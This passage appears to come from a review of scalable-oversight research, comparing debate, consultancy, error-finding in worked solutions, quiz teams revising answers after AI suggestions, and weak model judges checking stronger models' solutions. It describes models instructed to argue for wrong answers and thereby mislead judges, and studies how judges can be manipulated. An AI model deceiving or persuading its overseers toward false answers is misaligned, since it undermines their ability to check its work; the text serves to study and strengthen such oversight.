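| One argument, no questions | 1.23 | 81% |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 57% to 59% |
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 84% to 86% |

The last column is a conversion from the printed formula. If a model argues for each answer half the time, the judge's average probability for the truth is (p_T + 1 − p_F)/2, which equals 0.5 plus a quarter of the score difference. The quadratic form of the new metric therefore ranks the formats exactly as the old 50/50 design would if researchers averaged the judge's probabilities. The logarithmic form can rank them differently.

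The metric is still useful for thinking about training. It makes clear that the experimenter uses the 50/50 split to find out which case the judge would reward, not to forecast how often models will lie. It also gives the judge-alone score a meaning, as the reward a model would get for telling the judge what the judge already believes.

On this measure, debate beat the judge alone by only about 4 points of probability, which could be chance with 100 questions. Consultancy did far worse than a single argument, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that questioning an advocate makes a judge easier to manipulate. However, only the consultants were told that it did not matter whether their arguments were correct, and this alone could have made them more misleading.

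In all of these experiments, the researchers told the models which answer to defend, so the results hold only if a model told to lie argues about as well as one that deceives without being told to. Khan and colleagues observed that their models often conceded when defending a wrong answer, at least before the researchers adjusted the instructions.

### Stronger judges and stronger debaters

Debate stays useful only if judges keep up as debaters improve. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had 13 models judge and debate in every combination, using the same model for both debaters in a match. A judge beat the debaters by picking the right answer. The study gave each model two Elo ratings, the kind used in chess, one as a judge and one as a debater, and compared them with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better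 of two answers.

On TruthfulQA, more capable models were better judges, but they were no better at defeating a judge as debaters. This is roughly as expected, because a stronger model also makes the honest side stronger. QuALITY and PrOntoQA gave similar results, while on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, judge and debater ratings mostly did not change with capability. Engels and colleagues consider the pattern promising because it suggests a good judge could remain effective against very persuasive debaters.

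But they estimate that oversight by debate would succeed only 51.7% of the time against a model rated 400 points above the judge, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The strongest and weakest models on their list were only 274 points apart, so this estimate extrapolates beyond the data.

A more basic objection is that the difficulty of the questions never changed, since every model judged and debated the same 20 from each test. A stronger judge can answer more of them without the debate, so a rising rating may partly measure the judge's own knowledge. This is less of a concern on QuALITY, where the judge could not see the story, although models may have read these public-domain stories in training.

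Fixed questions could also hide an advantage for stronger debaters, because a better model has little to add if a weaker one can already find the best quotations for both sides. In practice, people would give stronger models harder questions, and the honest side might then be unable to explain its case in terms the judge can follow. Testing this would require questions that get harder as the debaters improve, along with the judge's score on the same questions without a debate.

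## Studies that drop the fixed options

The judge in a two-answer debate knows that one of the answers is right. People who use a model at work usually have only its answer, perhaps with a page of reasoning, and, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out, they have to decide whether to accept it. Three recent projects come closer to this situation. In one, the supervisor looks for an error in a worked solution. In another, people answer first and then see what AI systems suggest. In the third, a weaker model accepts or rejects a single answer from a stronger one.

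### Finding the error in a solution

A judge can reject a bad solution for the wrong reason, and a test that records only the verdict will count this as a success. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and three colleagues collected long solutions in which experts had identified the mistakes. The judge has to say whether a solution is correct and, if it isn't, what is wrong with it.

| Dataset | What the judge checks | Usable samples | All samples |
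|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | Model-written solutions to medical exam questions | 222 | 319 |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Correct solutions and flawed ones written by experts | 382 | 396 |
| Modified TheoremQA | Correct and flawed model-written solutions to theorem problems | 190 | 190 |
| Python650 | Arguments for and against a program | 1,266 | 1,296 |
| CELS, law | Solutions marked sentence by sentence | 40 | 40 |
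| CELS, Lojban | Solutions marked sentence by sentence | 120 | 192 |
| CELS, surgery | Solutions marked sentence by sentence | 212 | 220 |

Samples counted as usable only if the experts found the question and its answer choices unambiguous. The experts rejected 30% of the medical samples and 38% of the Lojban ones. In CELS, Recchia and colleagues also dropped any sentence on which a majority of the experts could not agree. According to *FindTheFlaws*, accurate labels for errors in long solutions are expensive and slow to produce, and few such datasets exist.

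Some arguments in Python650 correctly classify a program as right or wrong but misidentify the errors in it. A judge who checked only the verdict would pass them all. Recchia and colleagues therefore put these arguments in a separate test, where the judge gets credit only for explaining what the argument got wrong.

So far the judges have been models, not people. Recchia and colleagues tested eight, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and found that performance varied widely. They consider this useful because a model that does poorly on a dataset can serve as the weak judge in an oversight experiment, with a better one as the expert. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so an experimenter would have to check which pairs still have a suitable gap in performance.

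Scores for naming the error are less certain than scores for the verdict. Another model, a version of Claude Sonnet, graded each judge's description against a single expert account, or against only the first error in a solution, so a judge who found a different real mistake could get no credit. For two of the datasets, the "expert baseline" measures how often o3, rather than a person, agreed with the solution's author about the first error after seeing both the correct and the flawed version, with labels.

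### Quiz teams that answer first

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players in two tournaments. The players formed nine teams, and each team chose two AI teammates per game from a pool of 16 systems. Entrants in an open competition had built the systems on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

On the relevant questions, the team first agreed on its own answer, which Gor and colleagues recorded. The players then saw each AI teammate's guess, with a confidence score and a short explanation. They could keep their answer, switch to one of the guesses or give a new answer, and only this final answer earned points.

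The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4% of the time. The final answers were right 81.7% of the time, while at least one human or AI had offered the right answer beforehand 81.2% of the time. Teams sometimes worked out an answer that nobody had suggested, which cannot happen when the options are fixed. Some of the difference could also come from the grading, because human judges checked the teams' answers while a program checked the AI guesses.

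Gor and colleagues counted errors of over-reliance, which meant dropping a right answer for a wrong AI guess, and under-reliance, which meant keeping a wrong answer when an AI teammate had offered the right one.

| Situation | Gave up a right answer | Turned down right AI help |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1.7% of 666 | 3.9% of 998 |
| One AI agreed with the team | 0.5% of 604 | 64.5% of 31 |
| Neither AI agreed with the team | 12.9% of 62 | 2.0% of 967 |

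Gor and colleagues conclude that the teams were more often too cautious than too trusting, but the overall rates are a poor basis for this conclusion. In most of the 666 cases, at least one AI teammate supported the team's right answer, so the team had little reason to drop it. When neither teammate supported it, teams gave up right answers far more often than they turned down right help. In these cases, teams that were confident in their first answer gave up right answers about as often as they turned down right help (8.9% and 8.3%).

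The 64.5% figure comes from only 31 cases, in which one AI teammate supported the team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one. However, these cases account for 20 of the 39 times teams rejected correct help. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. The players also had reasonable grounds for keeping their answer, since two of the three sources agreed on it.

These rates are approximate, because the two totals add up to 1,664 but the study covers only 1,440 decisions. They also leave out a common kind of mistake. When teams had no answer or were unsure, they adopted an AI guess 96.3% of the time, and the AI was right in 73.4% of these cases, so roughly a quarter of the guesses they adopted were probably wrong. These mistakes don't count as over-reliance, because the team had no right answer to give up.

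The AI systems' confidence scores were little help in choosing between guesses. Teams that relied on them when revising an answer were right only about half the time. Players did get better at choosing between AI teammates that disagreed, picking the right one 27% of the time early on and 75% later.

The tournaments also tested supervision of an AI that acts without approval. On another type of question, an AI teammate could answer for the team at any moment, and the team lost points if the answer was wrong. Teams could silence it for the rest of the game. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams gained from silencing it, although 73% of these decisions came later than ideal.

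The study was cheap, with $600 in prizes for players and $400 for the people who built the AI systems. But it needed specially written questions, a four-week competition to obtain the systems, two judges to check the answers and a third to settle disagreements.

### Accepting or rejecting one answer

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal replaced the human supervisor with a weaker model, the judge. A stronger model, the proposer, solves a problem, and the judge labels the solution correct or incorrect. Developers could use these labels as rewards in training.

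In the condition without discussion, the judge sees only the problem and the solution. In open consultancy, the proposer also argues for its solution. In debate, a critic (a second copy of the stronger model) first decides whether it agrees with the solution, which it may do, and then both models argue their positions. No model has to defend an answer it judges to be wrong.

The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver has to infer a rule from examples and draw the resulting grid. Hidden tests check the programs, and a grid must match the stored answer exactly. The table converts the published error shares into separate rates for wrong and right solutions. (The last row is the least exact, because its consultancy figures cover more problems.)

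| Proposer and judge | Wrong solutions accepted: no discussion / consultancy / debate | Right solutions rejected: no discussion / consultancy / debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B and 35B, programs | 65% / 61% / 33% | 6% / 5% / 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, puzzles | 36% / 49% / 22% | 17% / 1% / 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5, puzzles | 40% / 70% / 47% | 35% / 4% / 1% |
| gpt-oss 120B and 20B, programs | 40% / 42% / 42% | 5% / 7% / 5% |
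| Qwen3.5 35B and Qwen3 4B, programs | 32% / 38% / 43% | 21% / 16% / 12% |

On the puzzles, hearing only the proposer made the judges more willing to accept both right and wrong solutions. Adding a critic removed much of this effect without making the judges reject right solutions more often. Debate clearly beat consultancy for the first three pairs but made no significant difference for the other two.

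All five judges beat the always-defer baseline in every condition. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles itself. It would have been right 62.5% of the time if it had accepted all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions, and it was right 92% of the time with debate. These puzzles are much easier to check than to solve, which may not be true of a legal question or a research plan.

Elasky and colleagues suggest that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checks the critic's claims. In the gpt-oss pair, the judge did its own checking in 82% of the correct consultancy verdicts reviewed, but in only 31% of the correct debate verdicts reviewed. In one case, the critic pointed out that a program failed when the input was zero, and the judge wrongly replied that the program treated zero as a special case. Both conditions held for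 the three pairs that benefited from debate and neither held for the two that didn't, so results from these five pairs can't show whether each condition matters separately.

The size of debate's advantage over consultancy also depends on the judge. For the first Qwen pair, it was 14 points on macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. A simpler prompt for the judge cut this to 7 points, and using the 122B model as judge cut it to 3. Both changes together cut it to 2 points, a difference that could be due to chance. In each case the advantage shrank because the judge scored higher with consultancy, while its score with debate barely changed.

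A single objection from the critic accounted for nearly all of the effect. Further rounds of argument changed few verdicts but raised the cost. With the Claude models, a full debate cost about $1.55 per puzzle and a single critique $0.76, not counting the original solution. With the first Qwen pair, the corresponding costs were about 6 cents and 2 cents.

It is unclear how well these results predict what human judges would do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that people benefited from debates that did not help weaker models, so debate that fails with a model judge may still work with a person.

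### Why judging one answer is different

A judge who compares two answers only needs to decide which one seems better. With a single answer, the judge also has to decide how good is good enough. A standard model from the psychology of perception shows how much this matters. Suppose that each answer gives the judge an impression of plausibility, that these impressions vary normally with a standard deviation of 1, and that right answers seem more plausible than wrong ones by d on average. If half of the single answers are right and the judge sets the best possible threshold, the expected accuracies are

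$$\text{choosing between two} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{judging one} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{2}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. With d = 1, the same judge scores 76% when choosing between two answers and 69% when judging one.

A lenient judge whose threshold is one standard deviation too low accepts 93% of right answers but also 69% of wrong ones, and accuracy falls to 62%. The score for choosing between two answers stays at 76%, because the leniency applies equally to both. A two-answer debate can therefore hide a judge's general tendency to believe any answer a model gives, which is one of the main things an oversight study should detect.

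### One question in four versions

In one quiz question, teams had to name the element midway between boron (element 5) and fluorine (element 9) in the periodic table, which is nitrogen (element 7). One AI teammate used the right method but made an arithmetic mistake and answered carbon with 93% confidence. The other answered nitrogen, and the team kept its own answer of nitrogen.

The question could be turned into a four-option item offering carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and neon. A person who talks to the mistaken AI and chooses carbon probably followed its answer, while one who chooses oxygen made some other mistake. If the person chooses nitrogen, the experimenter can't tell whether they checked the sum, knew the answer or guessed.

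In a two-option debate, one advocate argues for nitrogen, the correct answer, and the other argues for carbon. A judge who chooses carbon has believed a false argument even though the other advocate could correct the sum. But a judge who distrusts carbon's advocate for no good reason will choose nitrogen and get full credit.

A judge given a solution to mark might read, "Boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9. Their average is 6, so the answer is carbon." The judge has to identify the second sentence as the first error. A judge who objects that boron is element 3 is right to reject the solution, but for the wrong reason. The experimenter can also use a solution that gives boron as element 4 and fluorine as element 10. The average is then 7 and the answer is nitrogen, which is correct, so a judge who checks only the conclusion will miss both errors.

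When a question about an element has no fixed options, the person first writes down an answer and then sees the AI's guess. Suppose the correct answer is nitrogen and the AI guesses carbon. Someone who changes nitrogen to carbon has been misled. Someone who writes oxygen and keeps it has rightly rejected the AI's answer but still doesn't know the right one.

| Supervisor's error | Four options | Two-option debate | Marked solution | Free answer |
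|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts carbon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rejects carbon but cannot find nitrogen | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Rejects carbon for a wrong reason | No | No | Yes | No |
| Accepts faulty steps that lead to nitrogen | No | No | Yes | No |

The entry "partly" reflects lucky guesses, because someone who rules out carbon and then guesses will choose nitrogen a third of the time. An experimenter could also record people's first answers in the other versions to see whether they abandon correct ones. The free-answer version makes this step a natural part of the task.

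### What the options had provided

Fixed options give every test a known chance level. The usual correction for chance does not apply to the following tests, which drop those options. *FindTheFlaws* scores verdicts with F1, which combines the share of accepted solutions that are correct with the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts. If half of the solutions are correct, a judge who accepts everything scores 0.67 and one who rejects everything scores 0. In the study by Elasky and colleagues, a judge who accepts everything is right 60% to 74% of the time, depending on the proposer. In the quiz, blind guessing would score close to zero, but always copying a random AI teammate would score 59%.

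Grading also becomes harder without fixed options. A short answer such as "nitrogen" is easy to match against the reference answer, but checking whether two people have described the same flaw in a proof takes more judgement.

Automatic tests make programs easy to grade, but the tests can be wrong. When Elasky and colleagues had models review BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, they found possible problems in 57% of them. One task asked for a series of dates that included both the first and last day, but its test accepted only a series one date shorter. Two debaters wrote sensible solutions, which the judge accepted but the test marked as failures. In an earlier experiment on these tasks, judges appeared to accept 90% of wrong programs after a debate, compared with 30% without discussion. Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference to the faulty tasks.

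They left out mathematics for a related reason. In a trial debate, the proposer's final number was right, but the critic had accepted a crucial step without checking it. Grading against a stored final answer would count this as successful oversight. Detecting such failures requires marked solutions like those in *FindTheFlaws*, which take expert time to produce.

Results are also harder to compare between studies. Quiz teams that already had the right answer gave it up for a wrong AI guess in 1.7% of cases, while the judge in the first Qwen pair accepted 33% of all wrong solutions after a debate. Because the two rates cover different kinds of cases, they are not evidence that the quiz players were better supervisors. GPQA Diamond Plus could help connect the formats, since its questions also exist as ordinary four-option items. An experimenter could give one group the options and another the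 worked solutions, then estimate how many people who choose the right answer could also find the error.
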